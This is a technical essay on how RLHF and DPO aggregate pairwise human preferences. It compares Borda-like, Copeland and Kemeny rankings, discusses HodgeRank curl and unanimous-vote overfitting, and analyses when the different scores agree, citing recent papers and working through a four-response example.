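Least squares divides the table of log-odds into differences of scores and a remainder. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) interpret this remainder in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. Their method, HodgeRank, accepts several kinds of pairwise measurement. When every pair has equal weight, the fitted scores are simple averages over opponents, so log-odds give mean log-odds and differences in win probability give the Borda count.

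In the example, A's log-odds exceed the fitted differences by 0.65 against B and 1.05 against C, and fall short by 1.70 against D. These errors add up to zero, as they do for every response. Jiang and colleagues call the errors cyclic because they favor no response overall.

The simplest way to detect it is to go around a triangle of responses and add up the log-odds:

curl(i, j, k) = ℓ_ij + ℓ_jk + ℓ_ki.

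If the log-odds are differences of scores, each score is added once and subtracted once around a triangle, so the sum, or curl, is zero. Jiang and colleagues compare this to currency trading. Exchange rates fit a single price for each currency only if a trader who exchanges money around a triangle of currencies ends up with the starting amount. When every pair has been compared, zero curl on every triangle also guarantees that fitting scores exist.

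Around the cycle A, C, D, the log-odds are 0.20 for A over C, 4.60 for C over D and −0.20 for D over A, so the curl is 4.60. A's equal results against C and D imply that C and D are equally good, but C beats D by the largest margin in the table. Over the whole table, the cyclic part accounts for about 32% of the sum of squared log-odds.

A large cyclic remainder shows that a single set of scores doesn't describe the preferences well. The spacing of the scores deserves particular suspicion, since training uses it. The word "cyclic" can mislead, though, because a large remainder doesn't show that majorities go around in a circle. Jiang and colleagues say that if the remainder is large, the data are full of circular preferences and may have no reasonable overall ranking, but the majorities in the example rank A, B, C and D in that order without contradiction. *Statistical Learning Theory for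 Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that preferences with a consistent order can still have non-zero curl.

Wills and colleagues also use the curl to measure how badly DPO must fit. They prove that the average squared curl is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, provided that no preference is unanimous. A larger network can represent the best-fitting scores more accurately, but it can't remove the curl, because it still outputs one score per response. If the scores are bounded and the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the excess loss is at least a positive constant times the average squared curl.

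The curl could thus be used to test the model, but many datasets allow only a limited test. A prompt with only two responses has no triangles. When there are more responses but some pairs are missing, every triangle can be consistent while a longer loop is not, and Jiang and colleagues separate this kind of inconsistency from the triangular kind. Their Netflix film ratings were unusual in covering nearly every pair. More than 99% of the individual ratings were missing, but so many people had rated several films that fewer than 0.22% of the pairs lacked a comparison. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of the curl to future work.

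### When a preference is unanimous

Log-odds have no upper limit, which weakens the penalty meant to keep the trained model near the old one. Suppose the old model writes responses y and y' equally often, and the gap between their scores equals the log-odds of y beating y'. If P is the probability that y beats y' and β is the strength of the penalty, the trained model writes y rather than y' with odds of (P/(1 − P))^(1/β).

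At β = 5, a fairly strong penalty, y gets 71% of the probability when P is 0.99, and 94% when only one judge in a million disagrees. If nobody disagrees, y gets 100% for any β. The gap in scores is then infinite, while the penalty for putting all the probability on y is at most β·log(1/π_ref(y)), which is finite as long as the old model could write y.

Few preferences are truly unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. If 80% of judges prefer y, three votes will all go to y 51% of the time. A single vote is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that this exposes DPO to serious overfitting. For one recorded vote, its loss is

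−log σ(β·h(winner, loser)),

where h again measures how much more the policy has raised the winner than the loser. This loss keeps falling as h grows and never reaches a minimum. Changing β changes how quickly it falls, but there is still no finite value at which to stop. IPO, by contrast, gives h a finite target.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three consistent votes. DPO moved towards writing only the top response at every KL weight they tried, while strong regularization kept IPO near the old model. They expect the opposite error to be more common in practice. When there are many possible responses and few votes, a response may appear once, lose, and never appear again. DPO then pushes its probability towards zero because of that one vote, although it would be sensible to stay near the old model.

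Still, a single unanimous pair is not always enough to cause this. Tsukida and Gupta note that a maximum-likelihood fit can stay finite where an average of transformed probabilities can't, because the other comparisons constrain the scores. Suppose the three votes form a cycle instead, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. Each response wins one of its two contests, so the fitted rewards are equal and DPO's optimum is the old model. The mean log-odds of each response would be the average of plus infinity and minus infinity, which is undefined. DPO has this problem only when some response, or some group of responses, never loses to the rest, and the simplest case is a prompt with two responses and one vote.

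RLHF has the same problem in theory, since its best-fitting rewards are also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because developers regularize the reward model, and training stops well before the rewards become extreme. If the reward gap stops at 3, the winner gets 95% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5, so the KL weight still limits how strongly the policy favors the winner. DPO has no separate reward model to protect it in this way. The argument is plausible, but it means that RLHF's protection depends on the reward model fitting the data imperfectly, and a developer could get the same protection more reliably by capping the rewards. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping DPO early can also help.

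Mosteller warned in 1951 that proportions close to 0 or 1 put unsatisfactorily large numbers into the table. The usual remedy then was to leave out values beyond about 2 on Thurstone's scale. In the four-response example, that would remove C's win over D (2.33), the only result that puts C first.

More recent work suggests that the KL penalty is too weak even without unanimous preferences. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds with bounded rewards, so no true preference is unanimous. But with limited data, the estimated rewards are unreliable for responses that the old model rarely writes, and the penalty doesn't stop the trained model from drifting towards them. Suppose a policy always writes a response that the old model wrote one time in a million. Its KL divergence is only 13.8, because KL uses the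 logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence, which uses squared probability ratios, would be on the order of a million. Huang and colleagues add this divergence to the penalty by changing one line of DPO, and prove that the resulting method needs good data only for the policy it is compared with, not for every policy it might have chosen.

Early stopping is an awkward remedy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) observes that the loss on held-out comparisons is only a loose guide to the quality of what the model writes, so a developer can't rely on it to decide when to stop. The paper's method trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which the models agree. The theory also limits the gap between the implicit rewards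 of two responses, which rules out the infinite gaps that fitting a unanimous vote would otherwise require. The method outperformed ordinary DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also performed well on one with 34 billion.

Theorists often exclude the unanimous case by assumption. Wills and colleagues require every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, and name deterministic preferences as a problem for later work. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a paper on a more cautious version of DPO, defines the ordinary DPO estimator by assuming that the loss reaches its minimum. The loss never reaches its minimum when each prompt has only one vote and the policy is sufficiently flexible.

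## Counting majority wins

The Copeland score replaces each preference probability with 1 if more than half of the judges prefer the response, and with 0 if fewer than half do. The average is then the share of opponents that the response beats by majority:

s(i) = (1/(n − 1)) · (number of responses j with P_ij > 1/2).

An exact split usually counts as half a win. A. H. Copeland proposed the rule in seminar notes in 1951.

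In the four-response example, A wins all three of its contests, B wins two, C one and D none, so the scores are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because it beats every other response by majority. A Condorcet winner always scores 1, and every other response scores less because it has lost to the winner, so there can be only one.

With β = 0.5 and an old model that writes all four responses equally often, the trained policy writes A 52% of the time, B 27%, C 14% and D 7%. Because the score ignores margins, each response is about half as likely as the one ranked above it, although 55% of the judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 99% prefer C to D. Lowering β to 0.1 almost eliminates D, but it also raises A to 96% and lowers B to 3%.

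Ignoring margins also has advantages. The ranking by mean log-odds depended on C's win rate of 0.99 over D, which is hard to measure, but counting majority wins only requires that rate to be above one half. Removing D changed the winner under both of the other scores, but here it leaves A, B and C in the same order. In general, a Condorcet winner stays first whichever other responses the developer removes, and adding a response can only displace it if most judges prefer the new response to it. It is still an open question whether A should win, since 45% of the judges put it last.

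### Training on majority labels

A developer can get the Copeland ranking from ordinary reward-model training by first reducing the votes on each pair to a single majority label. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this with the same argument that links the Bradley–Terry fit to the Borda count, except that 1 or 0 takes the place of each P_ij. At the minimum of the loss,

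Σ σ(r_i − r_j) = number of majority wins of i, summed over j ≠ i.

The left side again ranks the responses by reward, so the rewards follow the Copeland order. As before, the proof requires that each response's reward can vary independently and that every pair has equal weight.

When every judge has a complete ranking, the method also respects unanimity. If all judges prefer x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has at least one more win than y.

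However, the best rewards are again infinite when some response, or group of responses, never loses to the rest. This is uncommon with many voters, because a single dissenting vote can prevent it. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) found that the best rewards are finite for 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of judgments in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset. Majority labels delete the dissenting votes, so a Condorcet winner never loses, and the rewards are infinite in the case where the result matters most. Holliday and colleagues propose an extension of DPO for such cases, which gives the winner all the probability at any β.

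A penalty on large rewards makes the optimum finite, but it also determines the spacing between rewards. With the squared penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, at λ = 0.1, majority labels from the four-response example give rewards of about 2.29, 0.71, −0.71 and −2.29. At β = 1, the policy then produces A 79% of the time, or 95% of the time if λ = 0.01. Majority-label training therefore ranks the responses in the same order as their Copeland scores but does not preserve the even spacing of those scores. To get the 52% policy, a developer would have to use the win shares themselves as rewards.

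Xiao and colleagues object to a model always writing the majority's favourite, since this ignores everyone else. Their strongest requirement, which RLHF does not meet, is roughly that the model write each response as often as judges rank it first. In the example, that would be 55% for A, 27% for B, 18% for C and nothing for D. To estimate those shares, a developer needs each judge's first choice, which the pairwise table doesn't contain.

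### One vote per pair

Xiao and colleagues make the stronger claim that RLHF seems to work well in current practice, even though as a Borda count it can reject a Condorcet winner, because developers usually pay for only one judgment per pair. Every recorded preference is then already 0 or 1, so standard training is the same as majority-label training. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model ranks it first.

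This is correct for the recorded votes, but a single vote on a pair often differs from the pool's majority. Suppose a developer collects one vote on each pair in the four-response example, each from a different judge. A wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.55³, or about 17%. B does so 24% of the time and C 18%. In the remaining 41% of cases, either no response wins all three or, very rarely, D does. B, the Borda winner, is therefore the most likely Condorcet winner in the data.

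The expected number of recorded wins is also 1.65 for A, 1.95 for B and 1.84 for C, which is three times their mean win probabilities. If a reward model is trained on thousands of similar prompts, each with only one vote per pair, and treats them alike, it will fit the average of the votes, so its ranking should move back towards the Borda order.

Having one person judge all the responses to a prompt changes the odds that a given response comes first. The InstructGPT contractors worked this way. Xiao and colleagues cite that procedure as support, but they allow a single judge's choices to be cyclic, which a ranking rules out. In the example, a randomly chosen contractor would put A first 55% of the time. Averaged over many contractors, the votes still give P_ij for every pair, and therefore the Borda count.

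One vote per pair is thus a weak explanation for the success of RLHF. Xiao and colleagues themselves say the agreement with majority rule is largely incidental and results from developers saving money. They say the main limitation of the majority-label method is that it needs many more judges.

Some developers collect several votes and keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments do this deliberately and treat the minority votes as noise, while Xiao and colleagues say only that some studies assume it. Keeping only the majority label is sensible if the judges share one opinion and sometimes make mistakes, but if 45% of them really dislike A, it removes their view from the data before training begins.

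### How easily narrow majorities are misread

Even with several votes per pair, a developer will often misidentify which response a narrow majority prefers. The table gives the chance that the majority in a sample of independent votes matches the majority in the pool.

| Votes per pair | True share 0.55 | True share 0.60 | True share 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 57% | 65% | 97% |
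| 20 | 59% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% |

When the true share is 0.55, 20 votes are barely more reliable than one. The votes tie in 16% of samples and show the wrong majority in 25%. A developer needs about 270 votes on the pair to identify the majority correctly 95% of the time.

The Copeland score can magnify such errors, since one misread contest changes a response's score by a whole win. A ranks first by winning three contests at 0.55 each. With 20 separate votes on each contest, A wins all three only about 21% of the time. If the same 20 judges rank all four responses, the chance rises to 59%, because each judge puts A either first or last, so all three contests have the same result.

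### Cycles and the Kemeny rule

Majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose 6% of the judges switch from ranking A first and C second to ranking C first and A second. C now beats A with 51%, while A still beats B, and B still beats C. All three beat D, so they tie on the Copeland score with two wins each. Their mean win probabilities still differ, at 0.65 for B, 0.63 for C and 0.53 for A.

The chance of a cycle depends on the number of responses and how much the judges agree. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three judges, this chance approaches one as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the chance as approaching one as the number of judges grows, but this can't be true in general. If judges rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of judges grows.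 Real judges usually agree more than random ones, which makes cycles rarer.

The Kemeny rule uses the margins to break such ties, choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. If the majorities form a ranking, Kemeny returns that ranking, since reversing any pair would contradict more judgments. In the original example it gives A, B, C, D. In a three-way cycle it overrules the narrowest majority, here C's 51% over A, so it again gives A, B, C, D.

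Kemeny also handles pooled data better. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) construct two groups of judges, one of five and one of three, whose Copeland scores give the same ranking of seven responses. When the groups merge, the second-placed response overtakes the first, with six wins to five. The same could happen to a developer who combines two batches of annotations. It can't happen with Kemeny, because the number of judgments a ranking contradicts in the merged data is the sum of those it contradicts in each group, so a ranking that contradicts the fewest in both groups also contradicts the fewest overall.

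The drawback is the computation. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### Differentiable versions

Training adjusts a network by following the slope of a loss, but the slope of a step function is zero everywhere except at the step. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, therefore propose smooth losses for both the Copeland and Kemeny rules. Let Δ be the reward of the first response minus that of the second, and let v be 1 if the judge picked the first and −1 otherwise. The soft Kemeny loss for one vote is

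σ(−v·Δ/τ).

The loss for a judgment is close to 0 if the rewards clearly agree with it and close to 1 if they clearly disagree. As τ shrinks to zero, the average loss approaches the share of judgments that the rewards contradict. An and colleagues prove that if the best-fitting parameters converge as τ shrinks, the resulting ranking is the best by Kemeny's standard among those the model can produce. This result holds only if training finds the global minimum. Because the loss isn't convex and the Kemeny problem is hard, gradient descent may settle on a worse ranking.

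The soft Copeland loss is

−v·s(Δ) + (λ/2)·Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh(κ·(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)).

The function s rises from a negative limit to a positive one of the same size. A smaller τ makes the rise steeper, and a larger κ (β in the original) makes s flatten sooner and brings its limits closer to −1 and 1. The last term keeps the rewards finite, because without it the loss would keep falling as the gap between two rewards grew.

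The first theorem about this loss treats each pair separately. The best gap is finite, its sign matches the majority preference, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks to zero. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss also gets the direction right for a single pair, as An and colleagues point out, but it produces a Borda ranking over several responses. The theorem therefore can't show that the new loss produces a Copeland ranking.

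Their second theorem states that, in the limit as κ grows and then τ shrinks, the average of s over opponents becomes the number of wins minus the number of losses. Here a response wins against an opponent whenever its fitted reward is higher. The theorem holds for any set of distinct rewards, including a bad one, and implies nothing about the judges' majorities.

A short calculation suggests that the loss weights majorities by their margins, whereas Copeland counts them equally. Averaging over the votes on a pair turns v into 2P − 1, the majority's margin, so a 0.99 majority counts almost ten times as much as a 0.55 majority. When s is nearly a step and λ is small, minimizing the loss maximizes the total margin of the majorities that the ranking respects, which is the Kemeny rule. When λ is large, the gaps stay small and s is almost a straight line. The loss then becomes a least-squares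 fit to the margins, whose solution is the Borda order. In the four-response example, weak regularization puts A first and strong regularization puts B first. Using majority labels with the ordinary loss is a simpler way to get the Copeland order.

An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences among five, seven or nine options, fitting a separate reward to each option. The preferences were cyclic, nearly tied, or consistent with a single scale of utility. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority but was erratic near ties. Soft Kemeny ordered fewer pairs differently from the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. In another test, with several hidden groups of judges, soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner, which Bradley–Terry often missed.

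These results fit the calculation, because Copeland and Kemeny agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner. It is puzzling, though, that Bradley–Terry stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences came from a single scale. If win probabilities rise with the difference in utility, the Borda and Kemeny orders are the same, and a well-trained Bradley–Terry model should recover that order. Sampling noise or incomplete training may have contributed to the gap. The experiments involved no language models.

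### When rewards depend on features

These results assume that each response's reward can be set independently of the others. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. A developer gets a linear reward, for example, by freezing a pretrained network and training only its last layer.

They consider two basic requirements. Pareto optimality requires a method to respect unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to return the ranking formed by the pairwise majorities, if they form one and some choice of weights produces it. They prove that Bradley–Terry fails both requirements, even when the developer has every judge's complete ranking. Almost any method that minimizes a convex loss over individual votes, including the hinge and exponential losses, also fails both.

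A small example in the style of their proof shows how this can happen. Each judge ranks four responses by a weighted sum of two features. Two thirds of the judges use the weights (1, 3), and the others use (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Score for two thirds of judges | Score for one third | Fitted Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.88 |
| X | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.52 |
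| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | (−0.001, 0.0005) | 0.0005 | 0.001 | −0.0003 |

Every judge prefers Z to Y, but the fitted weights, about (0.35, 0.17), put Y above Z. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and those disagreements determine the fitted weights. Y and Z have nearly the same features, so ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement between judges keeps the weights small, and the fit allocates them to the comparisons that affect the loss most.

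Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but that no method using only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are linear. Their proof uses a response that beats all eight others by majority but lies in the middle of the feature space, where no weights can put it first. Some other response must therefore rank above it, and whichever one does, there is a set of judges with the same majorities who all prefer the middle response. The example also shows that a linear reward model cannot always rank a Condorcet winner first.

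Their repair, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights can place there, while respecting every unanimous preference. In the small case it returns W, X, Z, Y, as the majority wants. It meets both requirements and has two further properties. A response that most judges rank first comes first, and moving the winner up in a judge's ranking never makes that response lose.

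Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that with m responses the method may have to solve on the order of m² linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear constraints. The method also needs at least one set of weights that respects every unanimous preference. Without such weights, it can't fill even the first place in the ranking. Ge and colleagues guarantee that they exist by assuming that each judge's own ranking is linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues also found a wrong parameter value in the proof that convex losses fail, but say that the result holds once the value is corrected.

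Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each response's reward deviate from the weighted sum, and solve one linear program that keeps the deviations small. If the majorities form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it. New responses have no deviation term, so after training only the weights can score them, and the weights alone can still contradict some majorities. They tested the weights on groups of five people who had each ranked four AI-written statements, using 500 questions at a time. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 22.7% of the majority preferences and 2.2% of the unanimous ones, while their best version reversed 1.7% and 0.4%. These figures measure the fit to the training comparisons, so the gap between the two methods might be smaller on new statements.

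A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their examples place the responses to suit the size of the model, and larger models need more responses, so the proofs don't show how often a large reward model would make such mistakes. Hollender and Kraiczy also find that the choice of comparisons can help. If the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences under some further assumptions, though it can still go against the majority.

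## When the scores agree and when they differ

The three scores pick three different winners in the four-response example, but for many sets of preferences they give the same order. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this. Whenever x beats y and y beats z by majority, it requires x to beat z at least as clearly as in the clearer of those two contests:

P(x beats z) ≥ max(P(x beats y), P(y beats z)).

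The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) also defines two weaker conditions. Moderate stochastic transitivity replaces the maximum with the minimum, and weak stochastic transitivity only requires x to win at least half the time.

### Why every transform gives the same order

Suppose that strong stochastic transitivity holds and x beats y. Then x does at least as well as y against any third response z:

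- If y beats z, the condition gives P_xz ≥ P_yz directly.
- If z beats x, then z beats x and x beats y, so the condition gives P_zy ≥ P_zx. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives P_xz ≥ P_yz.
- Otherwise x beats z and z beats y, so P_xz is above one half and P_yz is below it.

The transform Ψ never decreases, so Ψ(P_xz) is at least Ψ(P_yz) for every z. When x and y are compared with each other, x again does at least as well. If x and y face the same opponents, x's average score is therefore at least as high as y's, whichever transform the developer uses and however often each opponent appears. Apart from ties, every score ranks the responses in the order of their majorities.

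Conversely, agreement across every opponent distribution requires strong stochastic transitivity. If the condition fails, some response x beats y even though y does better than x against some response z. Then y scores higher under an opponent distribution that puts nearly all its weight on z, while x scores higher under one that puts nearly all its weight on y.

Some statisticians start from a different definition of the condition. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) defines it as an ordering in which a higher response does at least as well as a lower one against every third response. *To stay discovered* (2018), a paper on tournaments, describes the equivalence of the two definitions as well known, but reports finding no published proof and gives its own.

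The Bradley–Terry model is a special case because it sets P_xz to σ(r(x) − r(z)), which rises with r(x), so a response with a higher reward does better against every other response. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) makes the same point about any model in which the win probability is an increasing function of a difference in scores. Strong stochastic transitivity allows more than these models do. If x beats y with probability 0.6 and y beats z with probability 0.7, Bradley–Terry fixes the probability that x beats z at 0.778, while strong stochastic transitivity allows any value from 0.7 upwards.

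### How the four-response example fails

Every chain of three responses in the example violates the condition:

| Chain | Required for first over last | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A, B, D | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| A, C, D | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| B, C, D | 0.99 | 0.90 |

All four chains satisfy the moderate condition, so moderate transitivity is not enough to make the scores agree. A developer who checks only for majority cycles will find nothing wrong with this table.

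With one fixed set of equally weighted opponents, a weaker condition than the full one is enough for agreement. If x's win probabilities, sorted from lowest to highest, are at least as high as y's at every position, every non-decreasing transform ranks x at least as high as y. The sorted lists are 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 for A; 0.45, 0.60, 0.90 for B; 0.40, 0.45, 0.99 for C; and 0.01, 0.10, 0.45 for D. D's list is the lowest at every position, so every such transform puts D last. Among A, B and C, no list is at least as high as another at every position, so transforms can disagree about which response ranks first.

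### The same order can still train different policies

Strong stochastic transitivity settles the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. Suppose x beats y with probability 0.75, y beats z with probability 0.99, and Bradley–Terry holds, so x beats z with probability of about 0.997. The old model writes all three equally often. To put the scores on a comparable scale, choose β separately for each one so that the trained policy writes x 100 times as often as z:

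| Score | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Mean win probability | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Copeland score | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Log-odds give y the largest share because they place z far below the other two, which makes the gap between x and y small by comparison. The choice of transform therefore matters even when the judges fit the model perfectly.

### How pooling breaks the condition

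In the four-response example, each judge has a fixed ranking and so satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but the pooled judgments violate it.

The two majorities in a chain are different groups of people. In the example, 55% of judges prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to D, but only the judges in both groups have to prefer A to D, and those percentages guarantee an overlap of just 45%. If every judge has a ranking, the most that one can say in general is

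P_xz ≥ P_xy + P_yz − 1.

Two majorities of just over one half therefore guarantee almost nothing about the third contest, so judges who are each consistent can together produce a cycle. But if x beats y, y beats z and z beats x by the same majority, the inequality limits that majority to at most two thirds.

Pooling does no harm if opinions vary in the same way for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider judges whose utility for each response is the pool's average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the chance that x beats y depends only on the gap between their average utilities, and a larger gap never lowers it, so the pool satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Under a mild further assumption, they prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility, and by the argument above the other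 scores must agree. A divisive response like A breaks the assumption of identical distributions, because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about D.

Another problem with real datasets is that the pool of judges can change from one pair to the next. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each judge sees only a few responses, with no guarantee about which judges see which responses. If one group compares A with B and another compares B with D, even the weak inequality above can fail.

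### Averaging before or after the transform

The scores so far pool the judges first and then transform the result. A developer could instead transform each judge's own probability and average afterwards. With two responses, X and Y, this can already change the winner. Suppose 70% of the judges each choose Y with probability 0.30, and the other 30% each choose it with probability 0.95:

| | 70% of judges | 30% of judges | Average | Winner |
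|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing Y | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.495 | X |
| Log-odds of choosing Y | −0.85 | 2.94 | +0.29 | Y |

Pooling first and then taking log-odds gives −0.02, a narrow win for X. The order doesn't affect the mean win probability, because that only involves taking averages, but it does affect majority counting. If 60% of judges choose Y with probability 0.45 and 40% choose it with probability 0.90, Y wins 63% of the pooled votes, although most judges lean towards X.

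Averaging probabilities is ethically close to one person, one vote, because a judge can add at most one vote per comparison, however firmly they prefer Y. Averaging log-odds puts no limit on how much a firm preference can count, so in the table each judge in the minority has about three and a half times as much influence as each judge in the majority. If every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, each judge's log-odds are differences in that judge's rewards, and averaging them is a utilitarian calculation in which strong preferences can outweigh a larger number of weak ones.

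Whether it is fair to give steadier judges more weight depends on whether steadiness measures strength of feeling. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* models a judge's log-odds as a difference in utility divided by a noise level that is the same for every judge. If noise levels differ, a judge with half the noise of the others gets twice the weight, even without caring more. A judge who always gives the same answer has infinite log-odds and overrides everyone else, and if two such judges disagree, the average is undefined.

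That problem arises in the four-response example, where each judge always gives the same answer on a given pair. Suppose a developer caps every judge's log-odds at plus or minus c. The average over judges is then c·(2P_ij − 1), and averaging this over opponents gives the Borda order, which puts B first. Taking log-odds after pooling puts C first instead, because nearly all the judges preferred C to D, even though no individual judge felt more strongly about that pair than about any other.

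Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study judges who state probabilities instead of picking a winner. One of their rules takes the geometric mean of the judges' probabilities for each response and rescales the results to sum to one. For two responses, this is the same as averaging log-odds, which gives Y 57% in the table. They show that the rule corresponds to averaging the judges' rewards under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several responses. The geometric mean is also externally Bayesian, meaning that if all the judges receive the same new evidence, updating each judge and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling and then updating.

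The weakness of averaging log-odds is that a judge can change the outcome by exaggerating. Take ten judges in the proportions of the table, and let one of the seven who lean towards X report 0.001 instead of 0.30. The mean log-odds fall from +0.29 to −0.32, and X wins. The mean probability moves only from 0.495 to 0.465. Park and colleagues propose charging judges according to their reports, so that honest reporting is each judge's best strategy under the paper's assumptions about what judges want. This would greatly change how annotation works today.

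The average probability is much easier to estimate than the mean log-odds. One vote from each of many judges is enough to estimate the average probability, but one vote gives little information about that judge's log-odds. The pooled figure of 0.495 could also come from judges who all choose Y with probability 0.495, and their mean log-odds would be −0.02 instead of +0.29. A developer therefore can't determine from pooled votes on this pair which response wins by mean log-odds.

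Pairwise votes on more responses help identify the preferences of differing judges only under strong assumptions. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cites a proof that pairwise votes can't identify the distribution of preferences among differing judges, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that the pooled probabilities determine the preferences of both types of judge in all but exceptional cases if there are exactly two types, each type follows Bradley–Terry, and the data cover every pair among at least five responses. The two results are compatible because the second assumes much more about the judges. A developer who wants to average log-odds within judges should record who cast each vote and collect many votes per person.

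### What training recovers when no rewards fit

Standard training doesn't use the judges' identities, so it pools their judgments before fitting rewards, and the pooled probabilities may not fit any set of rewards. Because the Bradley–Terry loss measures a divergence from the judges' probabilities, Pukdee and colleagues describe the outcome as a projection. Training finds the table of probabilities closest to the judges' table among those that some reward function could produce.

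They tested this with an artificial set of preferences that fits Bradley–Terry and a distorted version that doesn't fit but has the same projection. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the rewards fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the original preferences and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the distorted ones. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the distorted ones. When preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, more data bring the rewards closer to the projection, but the projection still differs from the judges' preferences. In the four-response example, no number of extra votes would correct the fitted model's prediction that most judges prefer B to A.

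Pukdee and colleagues suggest using their theorem about independent winning and losing responses to spot such misfit. They warn that Bradley–Terry may fail when, for example, someone writes the winner by editing the loser. The warning is useful, but dependence between winner and loser is a poor test of misfit. Even if a developer draws pairs at random and judges follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the two are generally not independent, because which response wins depends on both of them. The theorem allows for this, since it shows only that some independent distribution would produce the same preferences.

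The rest of their theory concerns how quickly training finds the right order. It depends on two quantities. The margin of a pair is the difference between the two true rewards, and the model orders the pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the margin. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs reveal differences that matter on the test responses. If it is low, two reward functions can make nearly the same predictions on the training pairs and still rank test responses differently. With high probability, for any threshold k,

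accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin of at least k) − D·C/(k²·λ),

where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the amount of data.

Their simulations with 16 items mostly support this. Spreading the true rewards evenly, which keeps the order but enlarges the smallest margins, raised accuracy most when data were scarce. When the rejected responses were all very easy or all very hard to beat, both connectivity and accuracy fell. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and increasing it raised accuracy only when the margins were already large.

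They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The broad pattern fits the theory, but the experiment used only four datasets, and UltraFeedback would be expected to do best on its own test set anyway. The experiment also can't show what happens when preferences are intransitive, because the test labels came from another reward model, and a model that gives each response one score can't produce a cycle.

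### Finer representations and disagreement

A reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes a score from that list. Two responses with the same representation must get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses this to split the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a model that knew every pooled probability, into two parts:

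- The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same.
- The agreement cost comes from fitting single scores to the preferences among the responses that the model can tell apart.

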